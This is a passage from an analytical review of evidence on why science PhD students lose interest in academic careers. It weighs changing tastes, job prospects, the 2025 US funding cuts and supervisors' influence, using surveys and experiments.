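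Students who thought themselves better than their peers were already keener on academia in 2010, and the difference had widened by 2013. It is hard to say whether the widening is a change in preference. A student who decides she is only average may enjoy research less, or she may think her chance of a post is poor and stop wanting it for that reason, despite the instruction to put job availability aside. The number of papers a student had published made no clear difference once the model included her opinion of her own ability.

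The panel is too small to give reliable results for individual fields, but in the life sciences, physics and engineering, students who lost interest in basic research tended to rate academia lower than before. Growing interest in commercial work was clearly linked to a lower rating of academia only among engineers, and caring less about freedom was not clearly linked to a lower rating among physicists.

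### Chance answers and missing students

Some students will have crossed the line between 3 and 4 for no real reason. Although 80% of the panel started above the line, these accidental crossings would balance out if nobody's tastes had changed and students answered just as erratically in 2013 as in 2010. About 800 of every 1,000 students would then be above the line in each year, so as many students must have crossed it upwards as downwards. If fifty of the 800 interested students dropped below the line by accident, fifty of the other 200 would have risen above it.

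In the panel, 25% of students lost interest and 5% gained it. Even if every gain was an accident, accidents would explain only about 5 of the 25 points lost, leaving a net fall of 20 points. The often-quoted finding that nearly a third of interested students lost interest is more vulnerable to this objection because it ignores the gains. After subtracting them, the net loss is a quarter of those who started out interested. Roach and Sauermann also repeated their analysis using the full change in each student's rating, without dividing students into interested and uninterested, and got much the same results.

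Another problem is that Roach and Sauermann measured each taste with a single question, which they acknowledge is less reliable than using several. They did so to cover many topics without making the survey too long. Random error in the answers usually makes relationships look weaker, so the real link between tastes and academia's appeal may be stronger than the one they found. A mood that affected every answer would be a more serious problem, since a miserable student might rate everything lower. Comparing changes in each student's answers removes the effect of a gloomy temperament but not of a temporary low mood. Still, students who lost interest in academia became more interested in commercial work and valued pay as much as before, so low mood is unlikely to explain the pattern.

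Only about 40% of the students eligible for the panel answered the second survey. Roach and Sauermann used the 2010 answers to see who had dropped out. US citizens and second-year students were more likely to reply, but interest in an academic career made no significant difference. This is reassuring about students' interests in 2010, but the 2010 answers can't show whether students whose interests changed afterwards were less likely to reply. A student who lost interest in academia in 2012 may well have ignored an email about academic careers in 2013.

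The missing students could bias the result in either direction. The panel excluded anyone who had quit the PhD by 2013, and quitters had probably lost interest more often than those who stayed, so leaving them out makes the fall look too small. But US citizens, who made up about three-quarters of the panel, were more likely both to reply and to lose interest. If they had made up half the panel, with the same rates of loss in each group, about 22% of students would have lost interest instead of 25%. Neither bias seems large enough to erase a net fall of 20 points.

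### Which change came first

The hardest objection to answer is that students may have lost interest in academia before they lost interest in basic research. A student who has accepted a job at a friend's startup may rate basic research lower partly because this makes her decision feel right. In the data, she looks the same as a student who lost interest in basic research first. Roach and Sauermann say they can't rule this out, because the regression can only show that the two changes went together.

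Some of the answers fit this explanation poorly. Students who lost interest in academia also became less interested in applied research, and they valued pay no more than other students did. If they were talking themselves into industry, they would have had good reason to play up both, since these are two of its main attractions. The small differences in taste in 2010 also came before the loss of interest, when all of these students still rated academia 4 or 5. But those who later lost interest already rated it slightly lower, so these differences may partly reflect existing doubts.

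A third survey between the other two could have shown whether interest in basic research fell before academia's rating did. If so, changing tastes would be the more plausible cause of the lower rating.

The panel also includes only PhD students. Some of them might have lost interest in fundamental research even if they had spent the same three years working in a company. The regression controls for marriage and children, neither of which was clearly linked to losing interest, but it cannot control for growing older. The panel is therefore good evidence that preferences change during the PhD, but weaker evidence that the PhD causes the change. To show that, researchers would need to follow similar people who wanted to do a PhD but did something else.

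### What students remember

Other surveys also found that interest in academia declines, but not all of them are independent of the panel. Sauermann and Roach compared early- and late-stage students using a 2010 survey of 4,109 students, and the panel's first answers came from that same survey round. The late-stage students were not in the panel, but they attended the same universities and answered the same questions in the same year.

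That survey does help to show where students' interest went. In chemistry, 37% of late-stage students called a research job in an established firm extremely attractive, compared with 23% of early-stage students. Fewer late-stage than early-stage students called teaching-focused faculty posts extremely attractive, both in the life sciences (21% against 25%) and in chemistry (16% against 21%). In physics, where academia is most popular, only 14% of late-stage students found faculty research unattractive, though that was twice the share among early-stage students.

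An older survey, *At Cross Purposes* (Golde and Dore, 2001), covers a wider range of subjects. Its respondents were 4,114 US doctoral students in eleven arts and science subjects, from philosophy to chemistry, all in their third year or later in 1999. Asked to recall how their interest in a faculty career had changed since they started, 35% said it had declined and 21% said it had increased.

The two surveys counted different things, so those 21% need not conflict with the panel, in which only 5% gained interest. Golde and Dore's survey would count a student who went from finding academia "attractive" to finding it "extremely attractive" as having gained interest, while the panel would count her as having stayed interested. Golde and Dore also asked about any kind of faculty career, including posts at small teaching colleges. A student who gave up on working at a research university but came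 to love teaching could therefore say that her interest had grown.

Declines were more common in the sciences. Roach and Sauermann note that 43% of students in biological sciences and 40% in physical sciences reported a decline, compared with 29% in the humanities. Scientists have more jobs to choose from outside universities, which may be part of the reason. In the survey as a whole, 40% of students said they had become more interested in private-sector research, and only 10% said they had become less interested.

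Golde and Dore also asked students who were still interested in faculty careers what had influenced them. Enjoyment of research had made 72% of them more interested and only 8% less so. The tenure and promotion process had put off 49% to some extent, and the expected workload 32%. These students liked the work but disliked its conditions, which is more consistent with students learning about the job than with their tastes changing. But the question excluded students who had lost interest, who might have answered differently.

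*A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* surveyed people with PhDs in the field about their career interests at the start of the PhD, at the end of it and at the time of the survey. Those working in teaching, non-academic research or non-research jobs recalled being most interested in research-focused academia at the start and in their current type of job by the end. Some of them probably did change their minds during the PhD. But someone who has worked happily as a science writer for five years may remember wanting to be one earlier than she really did.

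Connolly and Austin avoided part of this problem by following about 2,000 doctoral students at three US universities. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, reported that the share interested in tenure-track careers fell from 53% in 2009 to 43% in 2011. This 10-point drop in two years compares with a 20-point drop in three years in the panel.

The two teams' findings on teaching conflict, however. In Connolly and Austin's study, the share of students who were extremely interested in teaching rose from 35% to 41%, while Sauermann and Roach found that teaching posts appealed less to late-stage students. Both could be right if students come to enjoy teaching but also see how little their departments value it. In interviews, students told Connolly that they had learned in graduate school how little teaching was valued. If a survey asked only about research posts, such students would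 seem to be losing interest in an academic career, even though they cared no less about academic work than before.

### Yearly interviews with biomedical students

The main evidence against a general decline comes from *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists* (Wood, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which followed 147 US biomedical students from the start of the PhD to graduation. Each year, interviewers asked the students about their plans after the PhD and where they saw themselves in 10 to 15 years. At least two researchers then read each transcript and agreed on the student's main career intention, if there was one.

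At the start of the PhD, 42 students intended to go into academic research, and at graduation 39 did. Wood and colleagues conclude that their data show no general shift away from academia. But many individual students changed their plans. Of the 39 students, 11 had never wavered, 9 had wavered and come back, and 19 had started with other plans or none. So 22 of the original 42 no longer intended to go into academic research at graduation. On average, students changed their main intention about three times during the PhD.

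Most of the disagreement with the panel probably arises because the panel measured students' preferences and the interviews measured their intentions. In the panel, 83% of life scientists found academia attractive early on, while only 29% of the students interviewed had academic research as their single main plan in the first year. A student might start out equally drawn to academia and industry, then settle on academia in her final year. The panel would have recorded her as still interested in academia, and the interviews as having moved towards it, even though she found it no more attractive than before.

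Leticia, a student Wood and colleagues describe under a pseudonym, shows that the reasons for such a change can be mixed. She began the PhD planning to work in industry and thought people in academia were too stressed. By graduation she had chosen academic research. She liked controlling the direction of her work, which is a preference for research freedom. But she also had a postdoc in a field she expected to attract funding, and she thought universities would be willing to hire her husband too. Those are reasons to expect an academic career to work out, and they could change her intention without making the job itself more attractive.

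The sample is also too small to rule out a modest decline. With 22 students leaving and 19 arriving, chance alone could move the difference by about 12 students either way, so the true net change could be anything from a loss of about 15 students, roughly a tenth of the sample, to a gain of 9 or 10. The researchers recruited a diverse group rather than a random sample of biomedical students, and nearly two-thirds of the participants were women.

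Even so, the interviews show that students don't only move away from academic careers during the PhD. They also give some idea of when preferences change, which Roach and Sauermann's two surveys could not. By graduation, 91 of the 147 students had ruled out academic research, including some who had never considered it. They did so gradually, with no one year standing out. In most groups, fewer than half of the students had settled on a career before the fifth year, and 35 of the 147 still had no single main plan when they graduated.

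Another student, whom the researchers call Megan, did not rule out academia until after her sixth year. She cited the low odds of getting a job and also how much of herself the career would demand, saying, "I have no fight left in me at the end of my PhD". She had always dreaded writing, but while working on her dissertation she found that she liked it and was good at it, and she became a science writer. No survey at the start of her PhD could have picked up that preference, because she did not have it yet. None of the 25 students who graduated intending to do non-research work in science had intended to do so from the start.

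Wood and colleagues found no significant differences in career intentions by sex or race, but with so few students in each group, only large differences would have shown up. Earlier surveys, including *Biomedical Science Ph.D. Career Interest Patterns by Race/Ethnicity and Gender*, which covered 1,500 recent US graduates, had suggested that women and students from underrepresented groups lost interest in academia more than others. But most of the 19 students who moved towards academia in the interviews were women, and interest fell almost equally among men and women in the panel. It is therefore doubtful that the PhD puts women off academia much more than men, although women may well start with less interest.

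The same research team later analysed 393 interviews with 40 people who became research professors (Jones, Hijara and colleagues, 2026, *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*). Of these, 21 had intended to pursue that career throughout their training, 12 had become more committed over time, and 7 had given up the goal for a while before returning to it. The study cannot show how common it is to lose interest, because it left out everyone who did not become a research professor, and 23 of the 40 came from a separate trial of career coaching for aspiring academics. But it does show that a student who loses interest in academia in her third year may later regain it.

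Six of the 40 had a negative view of academia for a long time. They typically objected to the pay, the insecurity and the poor work-life balance rather than to research. Their taste for research gave them a reason to come back if the conditions improved or came to matter less to them. Neither the panel nor the interviews can show whether students who lose their interest in basic research come back as often.

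### Newer evidence, mostly from Germany

Roach and Sauermann's students filled in the second survey in 2013, and the students Wood and colleagues interviewed started their PhDs around the same time or earlier. Since then, salaries in some industries have risen a great deal and fewer graduates have gone into academia, so the shares of students interested in each career could be quite different today. The findings on how preferences change may be less out of date, since a student still has to do research for a few years to find out whether she enjoys it, but only newer panels can confirm that.

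German data show a shift in the same direction as the US panel. Kaiser (2020), in *Geplante Wege nach der Promotion* ("Planned paths after the doctorate"), used a 2015 survey to study 1,261 doctoral students who recalled starting out intending to stay in science permanently. When surveyed, 47% of them wanted to be working outside science in ten years. This share was 56% in mathematics and the natural sciences and 55% in engineering, but only 27% in languages and cultural studies. As in Golde and Dore's survey, scientists had turned away more often than humanities students.

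The 47% is not comparable with the 31% of initially interested students in the US panel who lost interest. Kaiser's students recalled an old goal and stated a current intention, and job prospects would affect that intention. The analysis also left out students who started without the goal of staying in science, so it could not count those who later adopted it. Some of the 47% will be students whose answers changed by chance, and there are no gains to offset them.

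Kaiser did find some of the same patterns as Roach and Sauermann. Having published in peer-reviewed journals made no clear difference to whether students had given up the goal, but their view of themselves did. Students rated their motivation and interest for a scientific career on a five-point scale, and separately their ability and opportunities. Being one point higher on motivation went with a chance of having given up the goal that was 13 percentage points lower, compared with 4 percentage points lower for ability. The motivation result is weaker support for changing tastes than it looks, because a student who no longer wants a scientific career will naturally report little motivation for one. Kaiser's data also come from a single survey, so we can't tell whether motivation had fallen or had been lower all along.

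Germany also has panels that follow the same people over time, but these have not yet settled the matter. Meuleners used a panel of German life scientists that begins at graduation, too late to record what happened during the doctorate. The *National Academics Panel Study (NACAPS)*, run by DZHW, a German institute for research on higher education, is better suited because it surveys doctoral candidates across Germany. The institute has documented six rounds of surveys for the group that began in 2018. Researchers could use these rounds to check whether students lose their taste for research before or after they lose interest in academia, if the survey repeats questions about both. No such comparison appears to have been published.

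## The view that students adjust to their job prospects

PhD students usually start out far too optimistic about getting faculty jobs and then become less so. In Roach and Sauermann's panel survey, students who were interested in an academic career early in the degree thought that about half the PhDs in their field could get a faculty research post. Three years later, they thought about a third could. Nearly a third of these students had also lost interest in an academic career by then. On one view, students lose interest because they learn how scarce faculty posts and research grants are and stop wanting what they probably cannot get.

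Students could easily start a PhD without knowing their odds of getting a faculty job. Before running an experiment described below, Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj (2021), in *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers*, looked for placement records on the websites of 56 US chemistry departments and found none for 70% of them. A student in such a department learns the odds gradually, as older students and postdocs apply for faculty posts and fail to get them.

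This view implies that universities could restore students' interest in academic careers by creating more posts. New posts would do little if students have instead lost interest in the work itself.

### Giving up a plan without going off the job

The view makes one claim about students' plans and another about their preferences, and the first is much easier to accept. In chemistry, almost nobody gets a faculty post at a research university without doing a postdoc first. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate that a three-year postdoc cost about $60,000 in lost industry pay in 2012. Suppose two chemists, Nadia and Tom, would do a postdoc only for the chance of a faculty post. Over a career, the post would be worth $150,000 more to Nadia than an industry job, and $300,000 more to Tom.

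If Nadia and Tom both think they have a 50% chance, the postdoc is worth $75,000 to her and $150,000 to him. Both figures exceed $60,000, so they both plan to do the postdoc. If they then learn that the chance is 30%, its value falls to $45,000 for Nadia and $90,000 for Tom. Nadia now plans to go into industry and Tom still plans to do the postdoc, although they heard the same news and believed it equally.

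Nadia has changed her career intention but not her preference, so her rating of the professor's job should stay the same if she can put job availability aside when she answers. The rating would then fall only if she came to like the job less because she couldn't have it. People sometimes do this because it spares them disappointment.

The panel and the chemistry experiment can test the claim about preferences. The best evidence for the claim about plans comes from a survey conducted after the 2025 US funding cuts.

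### What students in the panel expected

In 2010 and 2013, Roach and Sauermann asked students to estimate the probability that a PhD in their field could find various jobs after graduating and doing any postdocs. They also asked how many years of postdoc experience a faculty research post required, and how available research funding was to professors. The table compares students who stayed interested in an academic career with those who lost interest.

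| | Stayed interested, 2010 | Stayed interested, 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 | Lost interest, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a faculty research post | 49% | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| Expected chance of an industry research job | 63% | 58% | 64% | 60% |
| Expected years of postdoc needed for a faculty post | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Think research funding is readily available | 38% | 15% | 36% | 15% |

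Both groups became much more pessimistic about academia. The share who thought funding was readily available fell by more than half in each group, and both groups' estimates of the postdoc time needed to become a professor rose by about four months. Neither group became more optimistic about industry, so a belief that company jobs had become easier to get does not explain why students were leaving academia.

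The expected chance of a faculty post fell by 20 points among students who lost interest and by 16 among those who stayed interested. Roach and Sauermann treat this as no difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But the prospects view predicts a gap in this direction, and the data are compatible with a fall among those who lost interest that was anywhere from slightly smaller to about 9 points larger. The two groups also started with the same expectations and clearly differed by 2013, when those who lost interest put their chances at 29% and those who stayed interested put theirs at 34%.

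### How much the panel could have missed

The regression gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. The ratio for a change in the expected chance of a faculty post is 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.24. This looks about as strong as the ratio for interest in basic research, but it must describe a change from no chance at all to certainty. If it described a change of one percentage point, a 10-point fall in expectations would multiply the relative risk of losing interest by more than 500.

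A more realistic fall of 20 points would raise the relative risk of losing interest by about 14% (0.53^−0.2 ≈ 1.14), with an interval from 4% lower to 34% higher. For every 100 students who stay interested, the number who lose interest would rise from 45 to about 51, and plausibly to as many as 60. A one-point fall in interest in basic research would raise it to 96.

This regression holds students' tastes constant, so it could miss part of the effect if bad news about jobs reduced students' taste for basic research and, in turn, their interest in academia. Roach and Sauermann also ran a version without tastes and self-rated ability, and the result was nearly the same. In that version, a 20-point fall raises the relative risk by 13%, with a range from 2% lower to 30% higher.

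On these estimates, falling expectations explain at most about a sixth of the total loss of interest. Among students who started out interested, expectations fell by about 17 points on average, and 31% lost interest. If the relationship is causal, roughly 29% would have lost interest had expectations not fallen at all, or 26% at the far end of the confidence interval.

The true effect could be larger, because few people have a precise probability in mind, and random error in their answers would weaken the measured relationship. If half the variation in the measured changes were noise, the real effect of a 20-point fall would be about 29% rather than 14%, and the top of the range would be about 80%. Based on the panel, job expectations are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss of interest, but they could have a moderate effect.

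Comparing the two groups' average expectations is even less informative, because it misses any effect that all students share. Suppose the bad news about jobs lowered every student's rating of academia by one point. A student who started at 4 would drop to 3 and count as having lost interest, while one who started at 5 would drop to 4 and count as still interested. The news would have caused every loss of interest, yet both groups' expectations would have fallen equally.

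The regression does better because it uses differences between individuals. Some students' expectations fell a lot and others' hardly at all. If each point of the fall had a large effect, the students whose expectations fell most should have lost interest most often. The regression would still miss an effect that did not depend on the size of the fall. For example, a student might be put off when she first realises that most PhDs never become professors, whether that lowers her estimate from 60% to 40% or from 45% to 40%.

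Roach and Sauermann also considered whether the same news might put off only students who were wavering. They ran separate regressions for students who had first rated academia 4 and those who had rated it 5, and found no clear effect of expectations in either group. But the groups were small, so this check rules out very little. Among the 335 students who started at 4, a 20-point fall in expectations could have done anything from reducing the odds of losing interest by 13% to increasing them by 55%.

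One result from the panel does favour the prospects view. In 2013, each extra point of optimism about research funding, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of giving academia a higher rating by 1.32. There was no such relationship in 2010. The 2013 odds ratio fell to 1.12, which chance could explain, once the regression included tastes and ability. Students who love basic research may be more optimistic about funding, or pessimism about funding may have reduced students' taste for research, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

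Another limitation is that students in the panel estimated the chances of PhDs in their field getting a faculty post, rather than their own chances, which should matter more to their plans. A student who thinks that 30% of PhDs in her field can get a faculty post may put her own chance at 60% or at 5%. Self-rated ability captures some of this difference, but its link with losing interest could reflect enjoyment of research as well as job prospects.

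### Telling chemistry students the odds

Ganguli and colleagues asked students to estimate their own chances of getting a faculty job, and also tried to change those estimates. In autumn 2017 they emailed 9,141 people listed as graduate students at 54 leading US chemistry departments, and 1,330 answered the survey. On average, students put their own chance of eventually holding a tenure-track post at a US research university at 24%, and they thought about the same share of PhDs from their department would get one.

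The true share was around 5%. In 2016, for instance, research universities advertised 152 tenure-track posts in chemistry, while about 2,700 people completed a chemistry PhD. Students' estimates of how much they would publish were even less accurate. These added up to 310 first-author papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* by the end of the PhD, compared with the six or seven expected from past rates.

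The 5% figure is somewhat too low, because Ganguli and colleagues calculated placement rates by searching a 2015 directory of chemistry faculty for people who graduated between 2008 and 2010. They missed anyone hired later or by another kind of department. Even so, no department's rate was above 10%, and 45% of students estimated their own department's rate at more than 20%.

Students who expected a 10-percentage-point higher share of their department's graduates to become faculty put their own chance of doing a postdoc about 2 points higher. We would expect this if students adjust to their job prospects, but it could equally be that students who love academia both plan to do a postdoc and prefer to believe that people like them get faculty jobs.

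To separate these explanations, Ganguli and colleagues gave some students the true figures at random:

1. They grouped the departments into threes of similar rank.
2. In one department of each three, everyone who had answered the survey received a thank-you email linking to a website with past placement rates for each department. In another, nobody received an email. The researchers used the remaining department for a pilot of a different study and left it out of the main comparison.
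3. A year later, they asked students the same questions again. The main results use the 316 students in the two groups who answered both times.
4. Two to four years after the first survey, they searched online for what students due to graduate by 2020 were doing. This gave them 455 people, including some who had not answered the second survey.

Students who received the link lowered their estimates of their own chances by 3.8 percentage points more than the others. The standard error was 1.9, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to about 7.5 points. The most optimistic fifth of students seem to have revised their estimates most. On average, though, students who received the link still greatly overestimated their chances a year later.

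The link had no clear effect on what students believed about other graduates of their department, even though the website was about those graduates. Ganguli and colleagues call this puzzling and had expected the opposite pattern, if anything. Perhaps students forgot the numbers within a year but kept a general sense that their own prospects were poor. Chance may also have played a part. The estimated effect on students' beliefs about their own prospects was 6.0 points before the researchers adjusted for students' characteristics and starting beliefs, so the two groups were probably not perfectly matched at the start.

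The students also rated a faculty research career, again after being told to put job availability aside. Those who had received the link ended up rating it 0.29 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, with a range from about 0.07 to 0.51. If students stop wanting what they can't get, those ratings should have been lower. Before adjustment, the average rating fell over the year in both groups, by about 0.4 points among students who received no link and by less than 0.2 among those who did.

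Ganguli and colleagues suggest that learning how hard it is to become a professor may have made the job seem more desirable, because people often admire what few can have. I would not put much weight on this explanation, since they tested several outcomes and this one was a surprise. But the result makes it hard to argue that the information put students off.

### Why the postdoc result settles little

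About 34% of the 455 students went on to do a postdoc. The rate was 2.5 percentage points higher among those who had received the link (standard error 4.7 points). *Chasing the academic dream* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2022), the journal version of the study, also reports no effect on whether students did a postdoc.

An experiment with that standard error could easily miss an effect large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 12, and a 7-point fall would mean that one in five would-be postdocs had chosen something else. The effect would have had to be about 13 points for Ganguli and colleagues to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

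Many students also never looked at the placement rates. At least 35% of those who received the link opened the website, but perhaps not many more. If only 35% did, and the link had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those who saw the figures was about three times the average. The lower end of the range would then be a fall of about 19 points, so seeing the true odds could in principle have cut the postdoc rate among those students from 34% to 15% without the experiment detecting it.

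The likely effect was much smaller than that. Based on the relationship between optimism and postdoc plans in the first survey, a 4-point fall in expectations would reduce the chance of doing a postdoc by less than one point. Even correcting the students' entire error of about 20 points would reduce it by only 4 points. An experiment with 455 students was very unlikely to detect either effect.

Students might do a postdoc despite poor odds for other reasons. Ganguli and colleagues mention that some enjoy the research, some need a visa, and some industry and government employers value the experience. Students several years into a PhD may also find it hard to change course, or see little point in it, even if they would have chosen a different degree had they seen the figures before they started.

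Foreign students provide another small test. In the chemistry survey, they put their own chance of a faculty post about 8 points higher than US students did, after adjustment for sex, year of study and department rank. In the panel, they were also much less likely to lose interest in academia, but differences in how far expectations fell explain none of that gap. US citizens' relative risk of losing interest was 2.21 times that of foreign students before Roach and Sauermann accounted for changes in job expectations, and 2.26 times afterwards.

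### The funding cuts of 2025

Gradual bad news about jobs seems to have little effect on how much students like academia. A sudden shock might have a larger effect, especially on their plans. In early 2025 the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants, affecting about 3,800 projects. It also proposed capping what universities could charge for research overhead and began revoking international students' visas.

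In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur sent a short survey to the 13,240 PhD students and postdocs listed as members of biomedical laboratories whose management they were already studying (*Before the Exodus?*, 2026). The 916 who completed it were asked how likely they were to stay in academia and how likely they had been six months earlier. The share who said they were likely to stay was 22 percentage points lower at the time of the survey than for six months earlier.

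Three accounts of the survey agree that the share likely to stay fell by 22 points, but they differ on the levels. In the abstract, Azoulay and colleagues write that "barely half" were still likely to stay. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* and Kritika Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, an article for the Association of American Universities, both report a fall from 66% to 44%. Those figures match the Gazette's statement that a third of those who had been likely to stay no longer were, so 44% is probably right and "barely half" a loose description of it.

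The speed of the change is the best reason to attribute it to the government's actions. In Roach and Sauermann's panel, the share interested in academia fell by 20 percentage points in three years, or about 3 points every six months. The change among biomedical researchers was about seven times as fast, which is unlikely to be explained by a growing dislike of academic tasks such as applying for grants. Many of the cuts had not yet taken full effect in March 2025, so respondents were partly reacting to what they feared would happen next.

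However, these researchers reported their earlier views of academia from memory. In March 2025, they gave both their current views and their views from six months earlier, and many could probably guess the reason for the questions. An anxious postdoc might remember being more hopeful the previous autumn than they really were, which would make the measured fall too large. But people also tend to recall their past views as closer to their present ones, which would make it too small.

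Azoulay and colleagues could check respondents' recall on a different question, how satisfied they were with having done a PhD, because 262 of them had answered it in phone interviews before the end of 2024. The Gazette reports that their later recollections showed no sign of bias. This is encouraging, but people may find it easier to remember whether they were pleased with their PhD than how likely they thought they were to stay in academia.

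The response rate was also low, at 8.3% by the researchers' count. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career stage and in whether they had studied abroad, though more of them were women. But people whose plans had just collapsed had more reason to answer. If none of the non-respondents had changed their minds, the fall across everyone invited would have been only about 2 points. That assumption is far too extreme, but the true fall could well be less than 22 points.

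Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how far preferences changed. "How likely are you to stay in academia?" measures career intentions, and Nadia's answer would have changed once she learned the odds, even though she liked academia as much as before. The question also groups teaching posts and staff research jobs with faculty research posts under "academia".

We also do not know how much of the fall occurred among PhD students. A postdoc who hoped to apply for faculty jobs that autumn had more to fear from a hiring freeze than a first-year student did. If the sample were half postdocs and half PhD students, a fall of 29 points among postdocs and 15 among PhD students would produce the same average fall of 22 points.

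The government's immigration measures also make it harder to attribute the change in plans to research funding. The share of respondents who were likely to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%. Long (2026) reports in *America's Competitive Advantage Depends on Retaining Scientific Talent* that the fall was 30.8 points among foreign scientists and 15.8 among US scientists. A foreign postdoc who feared losing her visa might have said she was less likely to stay in academia even if research funding had stayed the same. But US scientists also became less likely to stay in the country, so visa fears cannot be the only cause of the change in plans.

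Many young scientists who thought about leaving the country still wanted to do research. Eos' *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States, Signaling Brain Drain* describes a *Nature* reader poll in which 79.4% of the postgraduate researchers who responded were considering a move abroad. Worried researchers had more reason to respond, so the figure can't be applied to all students. One neuroscience PhD student quoted in *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* had planned to become a government scientist. After the federal funding cuts, he desperately wanted to do science in another country, so his job prospects had changed his plans but apparently not his interest in science.

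Funding cuts can also affect preferences because they make a professor's job worse as well as harder to get. A professor with less money spends more time on grant applications and has less freedom to choose projects. A student who rates academia lower after the cuts, even setting aside job availability, might be responding reasonably to a worse job rather than talking herself out of one she can no longer have.

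Sadun told the Gazette that people do not always follow through on their stated intentions. Some of the 22 points may disappear if funding recovers, or if respondents find that companies are not hiring either.

### How to separate prospects from tastes

The 2025 cuts would allow a much better test, because they affected some laboratories more than others. Researchers could compare students whose supervisors lost a grant with students in the same department whose supervisors did not. They would need to have asked both groups beforehand how attractive they found academia, what they thought their own chances were and what they planned to do. In Nadia's pattern, students' plans would change but their attractiveness ratings would not. If the ratings also fell, researchers could ask students to rate a specific post with guaranteed funding and a normal workload. Students who still wanted that post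 would have been put off by the conditions, while those who no longer wanted even that would probably have lost interest in the work itself.

It would also be informative to study students' plans after funding recovers. Students who gave up academia only because of poor prospects should start planning on it again, while those whose tastes had changed should not. Researchers would have to follow people who had already left for industry, since some might want to return but be unable to.

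A larger version of the chemistry experiment would also help. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point change in the postdoc rate, researchers would need about 4,400 students, even if they randomised individuals instead of whole departments. They could show the placement rates within the survey so everyone in the treatment group saw them. Showing them to PhD applicants would be better still, because applicants who dislike the odds can still choose another degree.

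## The view that supervisors and departments shape preferences

PhD students learn most of what they know about academic careers from the people around them rather than from placement figures. They work for one professor for several years, alongside others in their department. On one view, what these people do, praise and make possible shapes which careers students come to want.

Suppose Omar, an invented biology student, starts his PhD equally drawn to academia and industry. His department could influence him in several ways:

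1. He watches his supervisor do her job. If she spends most evenings on grant applications, he may like the idea of being a professor less, whatever she tells him about it.
2. He sees where older students go. If nearly all of them take postdocs, he may assume that this is the normal thing to do.
3. He notices what people praise. His supervisor announces a former student's faculty post at the group meeting but doesn't mention the one who joined a drug company.
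4. He interprets silence. If she never brings up industry, he may conclude that she disapproves of it, though she may simply know little about it.
5. He finds out what he enjoys by trying it. Most of what he tries will be academic work, and Fawcett points out that some internships require a supervisor's signature, so his supervisor could stop him from trying anything else.

Sherman, Ortosky and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* that new students look above all to their own supervisor, because people tend to follow the norms of those who are successful and powerful.

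Watching others do a job and trying the work himself can change how attractive Omar finds a career. Praise and silence might do the same, or they might only change what he is willing to say in front of his supervisor. In the second case, he might hide his plan to leave academia but still want to leave as much as before.

### Which careers students feel encouraged to pursue

In their 2010 survey, Sauermann and Roach asked students how strongly their lab or department encouraged or discouraged each career for PhDs, on a scale from 1 (strongly discouraged) to 5 (strongly encouraged). Students rated faculty research as strongly encouraged far more often than any other career. This was true even in chemistry, where 46% of PhDs who were five or six years past graduation in 2006 worked in industry and 23% held a tenure-track post.

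A small number of students felt that their department discouraged some careers, mostly teaching and industry. Life scientists heard the most encouragement towards academia and especially strong discouragement from industry, although they were the least likely to get a tenure-track post. Only 14% of biological scientists had one five or six years after the PhD.

Many students said their department neither encouraged nor discouraged non-academic careers. Some of their supervisors may have discussed these careers and left the choice to the student, while others may never have mentioned them. Sauermann and Roach could not tell these cases apart, and they stress that they measured students' impressions rather than what supervisors said.

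Academia becomes less popular with students during the PhD. If encouragement strongly affected preferences, academia should become more popular, or at least hold steady. But interest might have fallen further without the encouragement. Sauermann and Roach did not report whether students who felt more encouraged liked academia more, so their survey cannot rule this out.

Students may also pay more attention to how their supervisor lives than to what she recommends. This would fit the panel survey, in which many students lost interest in academia but not in basic research. They could have believed a supervisor who said research was worthwhile and still not wanted her job.

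Some of the encouragement that students report could even result from their losing interest in faculty jobs. A student might barely notice remarks about these jobs while wanting one, but find the same remarks oppressive after deciding to leave academia. To check this, researchers would have to ask students about encouragement before their interest changed.

### What supervisors want for their students

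Sherman and colleagues surveyed 195 PhD students and 301 professors in science, engineering, mathematics and the social sciences at two University of California campuses. Both groups ranked three kinds of career. The table shows the share who put each one first.

| | Research-focused faculty post | Teaching-focused faculty post | Non-academic job |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students wanted | 34% | 21% | 46% |
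| What students thought their supervisor wanted for them | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| What professors wanted for an ideal future student | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| What professors wanted for their most senior student | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| What professors thought that student wanted | 47% | 17% | 36% |

Students seem to have judged professors' general preferences quite accurately and then assumed these applied to them too. Leong, Hegarty and Sherman (2024), in *Pluralistic ignorance and occupational choice*, attribute this to pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge others' private views because nobody voices them.

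The students may have been less mistaken than the table suggests. The professors in the survey were not necessarily their supervisors, and just over half the students were in the first three years of the PhD, while the professors were thinking of their most senior student. A professor may well hope that a second-year student will go into academic research and accept by her sixth year that she won't, in which case the second-year student would be right about what her supervisor wanted.

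The professors' answers also raise the possibility that students influence supervisors more than the reverse. Of the 63 professors who thought their most senior student preferred a non-academic job, 53 also ranked such a job first for that student. How desirable professors found research careers in general only weakly predicted how desirable they found one for that student. But professors reported both their own wishes and the student's, so some may have assumed the student shared their opinion. They also had a reason to present themselves as supportive.

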